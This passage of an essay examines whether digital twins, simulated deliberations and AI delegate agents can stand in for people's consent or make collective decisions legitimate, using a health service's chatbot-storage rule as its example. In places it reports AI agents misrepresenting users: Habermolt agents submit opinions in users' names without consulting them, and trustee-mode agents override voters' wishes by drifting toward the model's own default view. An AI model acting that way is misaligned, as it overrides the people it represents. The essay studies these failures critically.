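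The average distance between agents' answers rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. But the index fell by 0.058 instead of improving, a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Agents converged on the considerations about as much as real people did, but their policy rankings did not converge. In the real assemblies, people converged even more on policies than on considerations.

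Flechtner suggests that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies, whereas in deliberation the policies should follow from the reasons. The prompt may have partly contributed to this, since it told each agent to "Adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". Jang and colleagues found that a single line restating an agent's position can almost stop it from changing sides, so this instruction could have kept the policy rankings stable, but it doesn't explain why the ratings of considerations changed.

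The groups were also more divided than a real assembly would be. On the future of energy, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 real participants, yet every group of five agents included one from each cluster. Three of the five agents therefore together represented only five people. The pilot is evidence that an operator can easily create disagreement without getting the benefits of deliberation, but it was too small and artificial to show that nobody could get them. Flechtner did not test models trained specifically to deliberate.

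### When a real assembly is too slow or expensive

Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, are more optimistic. They point out that citizens' assemblies are hard to run often or at short notice, and argue that simulations should support human judgment rather than replace it. (They have in mind invented participants, unlike Low, Duys and colleagues, in *habermolt delegating deliberation to ai representatives*, whose agents deliberate for identified users.)

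One of their examples is a public health official facing a new virus. The official could simulate a deliberation about quarantine and travel rules in minutes, edit a short summary, and send it to the affected communities for comment within 72 hours. This seems reasonable as long as the communities have time to reply. The simulation would give them something specific to criticise, and Jang and colleagues also see more promise in using simulated debates to surface arguments than to predict opinion. If the emergency left no time for replies, the official would be relying on the simulation to predict the communities' opinions, which it did badly in the Shin-Kori replay.

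Another example is training facilitators for small-group discussions. A trainee could interrupt a simulated debate, see how the participants respond, and try again differently. The participants don't need to represent any population, but they do need to be difficult at times. Flechtner found almost no disrespect or sarcasm in the simulated discussions, so a trainee might learn to keep a conversation on topic and still be unprepared for a patient who shouts.

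Rountree and Gastil go further and suggest that local governments with little money could use simulations in place of advisory assemblies. This is hard to reconcile with their own principle that simulations should complement human deliberation. A council that has never held an assembly would also have no earlier result to check the simulation against. Comparing several simulations might only make the council more confident in a wrong answer, since six models agreed on the wrong answer in the Shin-Kori case.

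## Does a simulated yes count as consent?

A simulated assembly that gets public opinion wrong misjudges a group. The health service could also apply simulation to patients one at a time, by building a digital twin of each patient and treating the twin's answer as her permission to store her chatbot conversations. It would reason like this:

1. The patient's twin answers yes.
2. So the patient would say yes if the service asked her.
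3. So the service has her permission.

An accurate enough simulation could justify the step from 1 to 2, but the step from 2 to 3 needs a moral argument, which even a perfect simulation wouldn't provide.

### How many simulated yeses are wrong?

Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients would agree to storage. The twins are right 85% of the time, both for patients who would agree and for those who would refuse.

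| | Twin answers yes | Twin answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient would agree | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Patient would refuse | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

This simulation puts support at 57%, close to the true figure of 60%, so it does well as a poll. It is less reliable for collecting permissions, because 60 of the 570 patients whose twins answer yes (about 10.5%) would have refused.

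This share depends on how many people would refuse, as well as on the twins' accuracy:

share of simulated yeses that are wrong = refusers whose twins answer yes ÷ all patients whose twins answer yes

In an earlier example, only 18% of undocumented migrants would accept storage. If 1,000 such migrants had equally accurate twins, the twins would answer yes for 153 of the 180 who would accept it and 123 of the 820 who wouldn't, so about 45% of the simulated yeses would be wrong. An accuracy figure that looks acceptable for patients in general could therefore be close to useless for a group that mostly objects.

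The 85% is also a high estimate. Vendors often adjust their accuracy figures to allow for inconsistency in people's answers, and the best prompted twins in Park and colleagues' study matched only about 73% of people's actual answers. At that rate, about a fifth of the yeses in the main example would be wrong. The twins may also be more likely to mistake a refusal for agreement than the reverse. If they are right for 95% of the patients who would agree but only 70% of those who would refuse, their overall accuracy is still 85%, but 17% of their yeses are wrong.

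The service could act only when the model gives "yes" a probability of at least 99%. If those probabilities were reliable, at most 1% of the permissions would be mistaken. But chatbots often give nearly all the probability to one answer even when real people are divided, so the service would have to check the probabilities against real patients' answers. It would also still have to ask every patient whose probability of "yes" was below 99%.

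Whether someone "would say yes if asked" also depends on what she is asked and what she knows. A twin built from survey data predicts an answer to a survey question. A patient who tells a pollster that storing conversations is acceptable hasn't agreed to let anyone store hers. She might refuse if a form asked about her own records, and her answer might change once she learned who could read them. So the service has to specify the conditions under which it claims she would say yes, and most tests of twins don't cover them.

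### A contract that nobody made

Suppose the twins are never wrong, so the service knows exactly who would agree. The best-known argument that this still isn't consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker form of one. In his example, a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but nobody made him an offer. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it on Wednesday for $100.

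Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why this objection is so powerful. Consent makes a difference because a person has the power to permit things, and that power has an effect only when she uses it. The fact that she would have used it doesn't seem to give anyone permission.

Enoch also mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. Many patients may feel this way about their medical conversations. Even if a twin correctly predicted that such a patient would say yes, the service would wrong her by relying on the prediction, because she cares about being asked.

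Another objection is that hypothetical consent doesn't itself justify anything. Suppose a patient would agree to storage because the chatbot could then remember her allergies. The benefit to her then seems to justify storage, and her hypothetical agreement is only a by-product of that benefit. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. If permission depends on what she would agree to, and what she would agree to depends on her reasons, then permission depends on her reasons and we can leave out the hypothetical agreement.

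Some philosophers accept that hypothetical consent can't bind anyone but think it has another use. In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) defends contract theories against the claim that hypothetical consent can't create obligations, which she calls the "standard indictment". Her conference paper *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* grants that hypothetical consent may be unable to create political obligation, but argues that it can legitimate political arrangements. Enoch, who is unconvinced, reads her as saying that what I would agree to bears on my own reasons, and that in politics my reasons sometimes affect how others may treat me.

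Stark's argument, if it works, could help the service defend a general rule. The service might say that, under fair conditions, every patient would accept deletion after a year, so the rule is justifiable to all of them. But digital twins are a poor way to establish this. Contract theories are usually about what people would accept if they were rational, well informed or unable to favour themselves, whereas a twin predicts what a particular patient would say as she is. A patient might say yes to an unfair rule because she hasn't read it. To show that the rule is justifiable, the service would have to give reasons for it, which patients could then dispute.

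### Two reasons for asking people

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters in its own right. He answers the Transitivity Argument by comparing hypothetical consent to solubility. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may be able to explain something by the substance's solubility without caring which structure is responsible. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have accepted a blood transfusion because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If a doctor may treat her in all these cases, what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

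Enoch then compares unconscious patients who need blood but would have refused it. One is a Christian Scientist who, in his example, is committed on religious grounds to refusing transfusions. Another would refuse because he is afraid of needles, although he sees the fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man who fears needles. He isn't sure about the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is more troubling, because her refusal comes from a commitment central to who she is.

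From such cases, he distinguishes two concerns behind our respect for consent:

- **Non-alienation** is the concern that people's lives should fit their own deepest commitments.
- **Sovereignty** is the concern that certain decisions should be theirs to make.

Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a case in which his daughter, concerned for his health, won't pass him the salt. If he insists, she should hand it over. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but how much salt he eats is up to him. He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, but never the concern for sovereignty. He applies this to political authority too, though whether a simulated public can authorise a collective decision is a further question.

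If a patient would have welcomed having her conversations stored, storing them probably doesn't conflict with anything she cares about. Enoch's account also allows for degrees, so storing them without asking may wrong her less than it would wrong someone who would have refused. The accuracy of the prediction therefore matters morally. But if it is up to each patient who keeps a record of her symptoms, the service can't substitute a prediction for her decision.

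Even for non-alienation, a twin that predicts answers correctly may lack the relevant information. Suppose two patients would both refuse storage. One finds the idea vaguely creepy and wishes she worried less about such things. The other has thought hard about medical privacy and refuses on principle. Both twins correctly answer no. To tell the patients apart, the service would need to know whether each stands by her reluctance, which matching survey answers doesn't test.

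Enoch relies heavily on intuitions about cases, and he says they could be explained in other ways. Somebody who thinks only welfare matters could reject the idea of sovereignty and just ask whether patients end up better off. They would still have to count the 60 patients in the first example who would have refused, and the distrust that might follow when patients found out. But on that view a very accurate twin could in principle be good enough.

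### Patients who can't answer

Medicine already accepts some decisions based on what a patient would have wanted. If a patient is in a coma, doctors often ask a relative to make a "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would choose if she were able to, rather than what the relative wants for her. If nobody knows what she would want, doctors usually go by her best interests.

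A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates, such as relatives, correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only about 68% of the time. In 2014, Rid and Wendler discussed an alternative, a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. Critics replied that even an accurate predictor would use the wrong kind of evidence. A woman's age and religion might indicate that she would probably refuse a ventilator, but they aren't her reasons for refusing one.

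Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer this criticism in 2024 by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions. It would in effect be a digital twin of the patient, for use when she can't speak for herself. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate and would reflect her own values more directly.

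The personal data addresses only part of the objection. A patient's records could show a model that she has refused two operations but not whether she did so on principle or out of fear, which is the difference between Enoch's two patients. A husband who predicts her choices less accurately might know her reason. She might also prefer that he decide, even if she knew that the model's predictions were more accurate.

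Still, there is a good case for using such a predictor as one piece of evidence in intensive care. The patient can't take part in the decision, and waiting may kill her. Someone else has to decide, and withholding treatment is also a decision. If a relative would be right 68% of the time and a model 75%, consulting the model could spare some patients treatment they would have hated. Doctors can use the prediction without claiming that the patient consented, because the justification for using it is that the alternatives are less accurate.

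This justification doesn't cover a patient who is typing to the health service's chatbot, because the service can ask her before it stores anything. She may ignore the question, misunderstand it or click whatever makes it go away. But the service can do without an answer by deleting the conversation, which is seldom as serious as withholding a transfusion. And unlike a transfusion, which is for the patient, the records are partly for the service's own purposes, such as training later versions of the chatbot.

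The same reasoning applies to many undocumented migrants. The service may not be able to find them for a survey before it launches the chatbot, but it can ask any who later use it, provided that the question is in a language they read and comes before they have said anything they might regret. People not yet born don't fit the medical case either. Doctors who use substituted judgment try to follow the values of a particular person who has left evidence of what she cared about. A future patient has left no such evidence, so the service would more honestly describe what it can offer as a judgment about her best interests.

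A few chatbot cases may resemble intensive care. If a patient stops replying while describing chest pain, the service might reasonably send her location to an ambulance, assuming she would want it to. It hardly needs a digital twin to make that assumption, though a twin might help if she had previously refused emergency treatment for reasons that still applied.

### What if the patient appoints the agent?

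A patient could also choose an agent to speak for her, as people already do when they give a lawyer or a friend power of attorney. The agent's yes can then count because she actually delegated some decisions to it, so Dworkin's objection no longer applies in the same way. The important questions become what she has authorised and whether she can correct the agent.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website that tries this. Each user has an AI agent that takes part in online deliberations on their behalf. It works as follows:

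1. The agent interviews the user and records what it learns in a memory, which is a free-text document that it uses in every later deliberation.
2. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion as the user's, without consulting them. A user can instead send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews them about that topic first.
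3. Agents can propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and each agent ranks all the proposals.
4. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer one to the other. A statement that beats each of the others one-to-one always wins.
5. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user an action that a language model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

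At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each deliberation using cosine similarity, which is higher when texts are closer in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with "Technical safety governance is".

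This suggests that without a topic interview, the agents partly filled in the model's own view. Agents running outside the site, which presumably used a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as alike, at 0.747. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive either. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 autonomous ones, and the users who were interviewed may already have had more unusual views. Low and colleagues also acknowledge that variety is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. An agent could express an original opinion that its user doesn't hold, and two users could actually hold the same view.

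The main advantage of this arrangement over an ordinary twin is that people can correct the agent, but they rarely did. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. It seems more likely that most users didn't check the opinions, or didn't care enough to fix the errors they found, than that there was nothing to fix. If an agent has written 15 opinions, about the average on the site, and each independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 91%.

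Correcting an agent's memory changed its future contributions, but opinions it had already submitted to other deliberations stayed the same unless the user found and edited each one. The site also couldn't distinguish between a user correcting a mistake and a user changing their mind. Low and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as an agent becomes more active, because its user has more to check.

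For the health service, a patient's silence after her agent agrees to storage is therefore weak evidence that she approves. She may not know that it agreed, since Habermolt users need not be aware of most of the deliberations their agents join. The scope of her authorisation also matters. One interview that Low and colleagues show is about whether the user prefers bananas or blueberries. A patient who appointed an agent after such an interview would hardly expect it to decide who may read her medical records.

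A narrower appointment would be easier to defend. A patient could tell her agent to refuse any storage beyond 30 days and to ask her about anything else. Its refusal would then carry out a decision she had already made. But the more closely the agent follows explicit instructions, the less it needs to predict, and an ordinary settings page could apply many of the same instructions. The agent is most useful on questions she hasn't considered, which is also where her authorisation is least clear.

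### When is a representative good enough?

Even an agent with clear authority can represent someone badly. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a good representative as one that simulates a person's behaviour so that a group's decision procedure produces an outcome equivalent to the one it would produce if the person took part. The agent doesn't have to use the person's words. It shouldn't matter, for example, if a patient writes "I'd rather you didn't keep this" and her agent writes "Please delete it".

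Jarrett and colleagues argue that comparing the agent's statements with the person's is too strict in one way, because it penalises harmless differences in style. It can also be too lenient, because small errors may grow over several rounds of discussion. Their measure therefore compares outcomes:

loss from representation = largest gap between the expected value of the outcome with the real people and with their representatives

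The score is the largest gap across a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing the outcome, and a score of zero is best.

The researchers tested the idea on data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms. The opinions still came from people, so the models replaced people in only one step.

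When trained models wrote some or all of the criticisms, the revised statements scored about as well as when people wrote them. Untrained models did noticeably worse. Another model produced the scores by estimating how much each participant would agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues note that only people's own endorsement can settle whether an agent represents them.

In one of their examples, a participant agreed with a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Writing for this person, the smaller trained model only agreed with the draft and praised it, while the larger one kept the warning. On another measure, a language model compared the revised statements, and replacing a single person's criticism made little difference even when an untrained model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard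 unusual criticisms.

Equivalent outcomes are a problematic test of consent because an agent can misrepresent a person without changing the group's decision. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients vote for storage of their records, and one of the 100 opponents has an agent that mistakenly votes yes. Storage wins either way, so the agent passes if the service checks only the result of this vote. Testing the agent under a broader set of decision procedures, including one in which each patient decides about her own records, would expose the error. Defining representation by equivalent outcomes can therefore be useful for designing and testing group decisions, which is what Jarrett and colleagues intend. They explicitly don't propose using such agents as substitutes for human accountability.

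### Should an agent follow wishes or interests?

An appointed agent might also know what a patient wants but think it a mistake. Political theorists debate whether elected representatives should follow their constituents' wishes in similar cases. A delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes for what he or she judges best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

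Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with four language models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no vote would be for that person on a scale from 0 to 100, at different times in the future. The researchers then combined the estimates. In the simpler of their two methods, this amounts to:

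value of a vote = (1 − w) × short-term value + w × long-term value

The weight w is the importance given to the long term. Suppose a model rates storage for a patient at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and rates deletion at 60 in the short term and 50 in the long term. If w is 0.2, storage scores 48 and deletion 58, so the trustee refuses storage. If w is 0.5, storage scores 60 and deletion 55, so the trustee agrees to it. Whoever sets w therefore decides the patient's vote, since her ratings are the same in both cases.

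When the trustees heavily weighted the long term, their votes on contested issues moved towards the model's default view, the answer it gave without a voter profile. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee, and the other three models moved the same way. Average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%.

The changes varied widely between groups. On contested issues, agreement with the default rose from 19% to almost 62% for Republican profiles, but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A trustee would therefore override some groups much more often than others. In the health service's case, it might most often override patients who distrust official records, if the model's default view was that good records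 improve care.

On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Agreement with expert opinion rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles. This is the best argument for a trustee, because people who lack information sometimes vote against their own interests. But the models' default views already matched expert opinion on all five of these issues, so the change could be the same drift towards the default, which happened to be right here. The smallest GPT model was also unstable. On raising tariffs, its agreement with the experts fell from 64% as a delegate to 3% as a trustee.

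The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's real interests. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users should know if an agent will depart from people's wishes. The health service should at least tell patients this. It should probably also let each patient choose which kind of agent she wants and see how it weighs the long term. Otherwise, she could appoint an agent to pass on her refusal and later discover that it had agreed to storage because it judged that to be in her interest.

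## Can a simulated public make a collective decision legitimate?

A collective decision binds people who object to it. Suppose the health service has to choose one storage rule for everyone, and 600 of 1,000 patients want their conversations stored. The other 400 must live with storage they never agreed to. A predicted yes isn't consent, but even a real majority doesn't provide everyone's consent, so the argument about individual permission can't settle this case. A majority may instead provide normative legitimacy, which is a decision-maker's right to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that this right exists, and either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other.

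Suppose the service builds a digital twin of every patient, and each twin votes exactly as its patient would have voted in a referendum. Storage wins by 60% to 40%, as it would have in the referendum. Whether the simulated vote is enough to make the decision legitimate depends on what legitimacy requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### If only results matter

The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended instrumental accounts of legitimacy, on which a way of making decisions is legitimate if it leads to better results than the alternatives. These accounts don't rule out simulation. If a health service makes better rules by consulting simulated patients than by consulting real ones, then on this view it should consult the simulated patients.

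But for an instrumentalist, the twins' vote is only one piece of evidence about which rule is best, alongside the advice of doctors and security engineers. It can inform the decision without authorising it. If the engineers could show that stored records would almost certainly leak, the service should delete them even if 60% of the twins prefer storage.

Results also depend on whether decision-makers face consequences for ignoring the public. Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, partly because governments that face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent one. A dictator with a perfect simulation of hungry villagers would know what they wanted and could still ignore them without consequence.

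### An equal say

Thomas Christiano puts equality first in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that because people disagree about what is fair, and everyone's judgment tends to favour their own interests, treating people as equals in a way they can all recognise requires giving each an equal say. A patient who loses the vote can still see that her view counted as much as anyone else's.

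*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), which is about online platforms for public discussion, similarly describes democratic policies as responding to citizens' preferences in a way that treats citizens as peers. A perfect simulation could make a policy respond to patients' preferences and give each patient's preference the same weight, but it wouldn't give patients an equal say. The service decides whether to run the simulation, what to ask and whether to follow the answer, and patients have no power over these decisions.

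Parliament could reduce the service's discretion by letting an independent body write the question and requiring the service to follow the result. This would be much better, and would give each patient's preference equal influence on the outcome, but patients would still find it hard to see that it did. A voter knows that she cast a ballot, and observers from rival parties can watch the count, whereas a patient has to trust that her twin exists and voted as she would have. If the operator let her inspect her twin's vote and change it, she would be voting herself.

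### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance at finding the right answer, and because people with any reasonable point of view can accept that claim about the procedure. Estlund asks the expert who claims a right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that knowledge alone doesn't give anyone that right.

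A health service with a perfect simulation is in a somewhat stronger position than Estlund's expert. Reasonable people will probably never agree on who the moral experts are, but they might agree that a simulation predicts votes accurately if independent researchers had tested it often enough. Accurate predictions of votes don't necessarily identify good rules, however. Estlund expects democracy to do better than chance partly because citizens pool information and argue before they vote, whereas a simulation that reproduces patients' current opinions also reproduces their current mistakes. Some patients could also reasonably reject a procedure that uses their medical records.

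Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse consent to an authority, that authority can bind her as though she had consented. Whether this applies to the service depends on what patients ought to accept, and the twins' votes show only what they would accept.

### Resemblance and representation

Someone might still say that the twins represent the patients. Hanna Pitkin showed in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that "represent" covers several relationships. A person can represent others because they authorised her, because they can hold her to account afterwards, because she resembles them, or because she acts for them. Pitkin describes acting for others as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

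A silicon sample represents a population by resembling it, which is useful for gathering information. Pitkin objects to relying on resemblance because we can hold people to account for what they do, but not for what they are like. Patients never appointed the synthetic respondents and can't dismiss them if storage turns out badly.

Authorisation and accountability can come from elsewhere, though. Parliament gives the health service its powers, a minister answers to parliament, and voters can remove the government, so the service can make many decisions without asking patients. If it consults a simulation first, the minister is still responsible for the result. The simulation weakens accountability when the minister tells critics that the public chose the rule, because this shifts the blame to people who took no part in the decision. A private AI developer has no comparable chain of authority,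 so it has more reason to seek the public's approval and would gain less from simulating that approval.

### Deferring to a panel that never met

A further difficulty comes from Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), which objects to giving panels of real citizens binding power. A panel of 100 patients may resemble all patients at the start, but its members then hear evidence and arguments, and some change their minds, so by the end they no longer think like other patients. If their decision is binding, other patients must defer to it blindly, because they haven't heard the arguments and have no control over the panel. Lafont still wants citizens to use such panels to inform public debate and challenge existing policies.

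Her objection is weaker against a perfect simulated poll than against a real panel. The poll shows what patients already think, so nobody has to defer to a view that other people reached by changing their minds.

Simulated deliberation is different. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a weekend of discussion would turn a 55% majority for storage into a minority. If the service then deletes all conversations, it overrides an actual majority based on one that never formed. A defender could reply that each patient's own twin took part, so she is at least deferring to a better-informed version of herself, whereas a real panel consists mostly of strangers. That is an advantage, but she still hasn't heard the arguments that persuaded her twin, and she has to reconcile the rule with the view she holds now.

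Members of a real panel can also explain their reasoning to neighbours and journalists, and they will live under the rule themselves. If organisers choose them by lot, any patient could have been a member. So even if simulated debates were perfectly accurate, which they currently are not, Lafont's objection would seem stronger against a binding simulated assembly than against a binding real one.

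### What simulated people can't do

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers, reports and products that propose replacing human participants with AI in research and technology development. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited cost, eight cited the diversity of the data, and six cited protecting participants from harm. Ten broadly favoured replacement, five were mixed, and one was critical.

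The review also lists technical problems, such as invented facts and attitudes that date from the model's training, but it accepts that better models may solve them. Its main objection would apply even to a perfect simulation. Agnew and colleagues follow the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation redistributes power to people who lacked it. A human participant can withhold data, opt out, complain or resist. Replacing her with a model transfers some of this control to the developer and eliminates some of it. For example, a participant who finds a study unethical can go to a regulator or a newspaper, which a synthetic respondent in a survey cannot do.

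English patients opted out of care.data, a programme to collect records from family doctors in a central database, and criticised it in the press. NHS England paused the programme in 2014 after doctors, patients and privacy campaigners objected, and closed it in 2016. A good simulation might have predicted the objections, which would have been valuable, but officials could have ignored a prediction in a way that they couldn't ignore real patients.

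A language model can produce text that refuses to answer or criticises the question. Prompted to respond as a patient, it might produce an answer that both storage options are wrong and that the service should let patients keep their own records. The operator can take up the idea, or delete the answer and run the prompt again. A real patient with the same idea can find others who share it, form a group, take the idea to her member of parliament and make the service explain why it chose that question.

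How much power people lose depends on what the simulation replaces. People who answer an ordinary opinion poll have little influence beyond the ability to decline, so replacing the poll takes little power from them. Replacing a public consultation takes away much more. Agnew and colleagues focus mainly on research and product development, where participants seldom have a right to make the final decision. Their argument seems stronger for public rules, which people can't escape by leaving a study.

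They also accept that some people may not want to take part. Few patients, for example, would want to spend an evening discussing how long a chatbot keeps its logs. They say a representative process would ask people whether they want to give up their role. The service could ask patients which kinds of rules it may settle with the help of a simulation, and let them reopen any decision. Those rules would then have some real authorisation from patients.

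Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, asked 19 researchers who conduct interviews for a living to try simulation. Each brought a transcript from a recent study, on subjects such as gig work or the transport needs of people with limited mobility, then wrote a description of a participant and interviewed a language model playing that person.

At first, the researchers were surprised by how closely the model's stories resembled those they had heard from people. After several exchanges, they noticed that the answers lacked depth and context. They also raised concerns that would remain even if the answers were more realistic. The people being imitated had no chance to consent or to influence the interview, and the researcher's assumptions shaped it more because she had written the participant's description. Some worried that simulation could erase communities' perspectives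 and undermine trust in interview research generally.

The group was small and had a professional interest in interviewing people, and the two studies aren't independent because Agnew worked on both. The point about assumptions still matters for the health service. If its staff describe a synthetic patient as "worried about hackers", its answers will probably be about hackers, whereas a real patient can surprise them by saying that she is worried about her husband.

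### Better than the realistic alternative?

These objections compare simulation with people having a real say, but many decisions involve no consultation. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) argues that we should compare simulation with what would realistically happen without it. He writes about the "reasonable person", an imaginary figure courts and regulators use to decide, for example, whether an advertisement is misleading. Judges usually have to guess what this person would think. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old.

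In open consultations, organised groups are much more likely to respond than ordinary people, and American agencies have received millions of fake or manipulated comments. Arbel concludes that simulation is a good compromise if the realistic alternative is no consultation, or one that commercial or political interests can take over. He adds that the case for real consultation is stronger when the stakes are high or a decision would deeply affect minority groups, and that simulation could free up money for real consultation.

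To test whether models can do this job, he repeated three studies of ordinary people's judgments with eight models and about 10,000 simulated decisions. The models mostly reproduced the direction of the human results. For instance, both human and model judgments of someone who skipped a precaution depended more on whether others usually take it than on what it costs. The models reproduced the size of effects less reliably.

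The third study was about hidden fees in a contract. The original human version surveyed both ordinary people and people with elite legal training, so Arbel could check which group the models resembled more. Five of the eight models were closer to ordinary people overall, which could easily be chance. On whether the fees were fair, the models' ratings were significantly lower than ordinary people's and closer to those of the legally trained group. That resemblance is a problem if simulation is meant to correct the intuitions of an educated elite.

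Arbel's comparison holds when a service would otherwise rely on three managers' guesses about what patients think. In that case, a simulation may well improve the decision. But once simulation is cheap, it can also replace consultation that would have taken place. A service that used to consult patients on ten rules a year might now consult them on two and simulate the other eight. It could spend the savings on reaching undocumented migrants, as Arbel hopes, but it would not have to.

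Whoever chooses the model and the wording can also steer a simulation towards the result they want. A storage company trying to influence a public consultation has to invent thousands of comments, which journalists or investigators may trace, whereas someone running a simulation can try out prompts in private. Arbel recognises this danger in court cases and suggests letting both sides find out which model a judge used and how, and challenge the prompts.

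His account also helps separate evidence from authority. Some legal standards are descriptive. For example, whether a label would mislead ordinary consumers depends on how they understand it. He thinks simulation raises the fewest legitimacy concerns for these standards. Other standards are normative, such as which precautions are worth their cost, and many are a mixture. For mixed standards, simulation can inform the factual part while people remain responsible for the judgment.

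The health service faces a descriptive question about whether patients realise that "we may keep your conversation" allows it to train a new chatbot on that conversation. If a simulation predicts widespread misunderstanding, the service has a good reason to test a clearer notice. It also faces a largely normative question about whether it should be allowed to train on conversations at all. A simulation can provide evidence about how many people would object and why, but the service can't treat that evidence as patients' permission.

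### Simulations that improve real assemblies

In *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues also defend simulation in democracy, but they propose using it to design better assemblies of real people rather than to make decisions. Their "digital twin" is a model of a whole community, rather than of one person, which operators keep updating with new data. The same team's longer article, *A replica for our democracies* (2025), explains that real experiments with deliberation can be expensive, ethically difficult and too small to give clear answers.

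A city planning an assembly on environmental spending could use simulations to help design it. The organisers would first check the model by simulating a past event, such as a vote on part of the city's budget, and comparing the result with what happened. They could then simulate several ways of recruiting members. They might find that a simple lottery produces a less diverse group than expected because some kinds of people usually decline, in which case they could invite more of those people. They could also compare one long session with several short ones, or majority voting with a search for consensus.

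Novelli and colleagues say they don't want to replace real communities. They recommend invented personas instead of exact copies of individuals, to prevent surveillance, and they want the data, software and procedures to be open to scrutiny. They think what happens after an assembly, such as whether published reports increase trust, depends too much on context to simulate well, so organisers should study it with real data.

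This is a good use of simulation in principle, because people would still make the decision. It is only a proposal so far, and an organiser who can predict how each recruitment method affects the discussion may also be able to predict how it affects the verdict. If predicted support for storage is 48% under random selection and 53% under weighted selection, a service that favours storage could choose weighted selection and present it as more inclusive. One safeguard would be for people who disagree about storage to agree on the recruitment method before anyone simulates the outcome.

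Some researchers have proposed digital twins that act as citizens' political representatives. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) more cautiously models political parties instead, using records of their past decisions and statements, so that people can examine the parties' reasoning. It cites concerns about privacy, manipulation and the loss of political skills, and presents digital twins as tools for making collective reasoning easier to trace, "not as substitutes for political representation".

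### When the developer has trained the public

An AI developer that simulates the public faces an additional problem. Suppose it wants to know whether its chatbot should remember users' medical problems by default. It prompts its own model to answer as 10,000 different people, and 64% of the answers are yes. The developer reports that the public supports the policy.

But the developer trained the model that produced these answers. If it had already decided that remembering things is helpful, it probably trained the model to treat remembering as helpful, and the synthetic respondents may have inherited that view. A simple way to describe this is:

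simulated support = (1 − k) × real support + k × support built in by training

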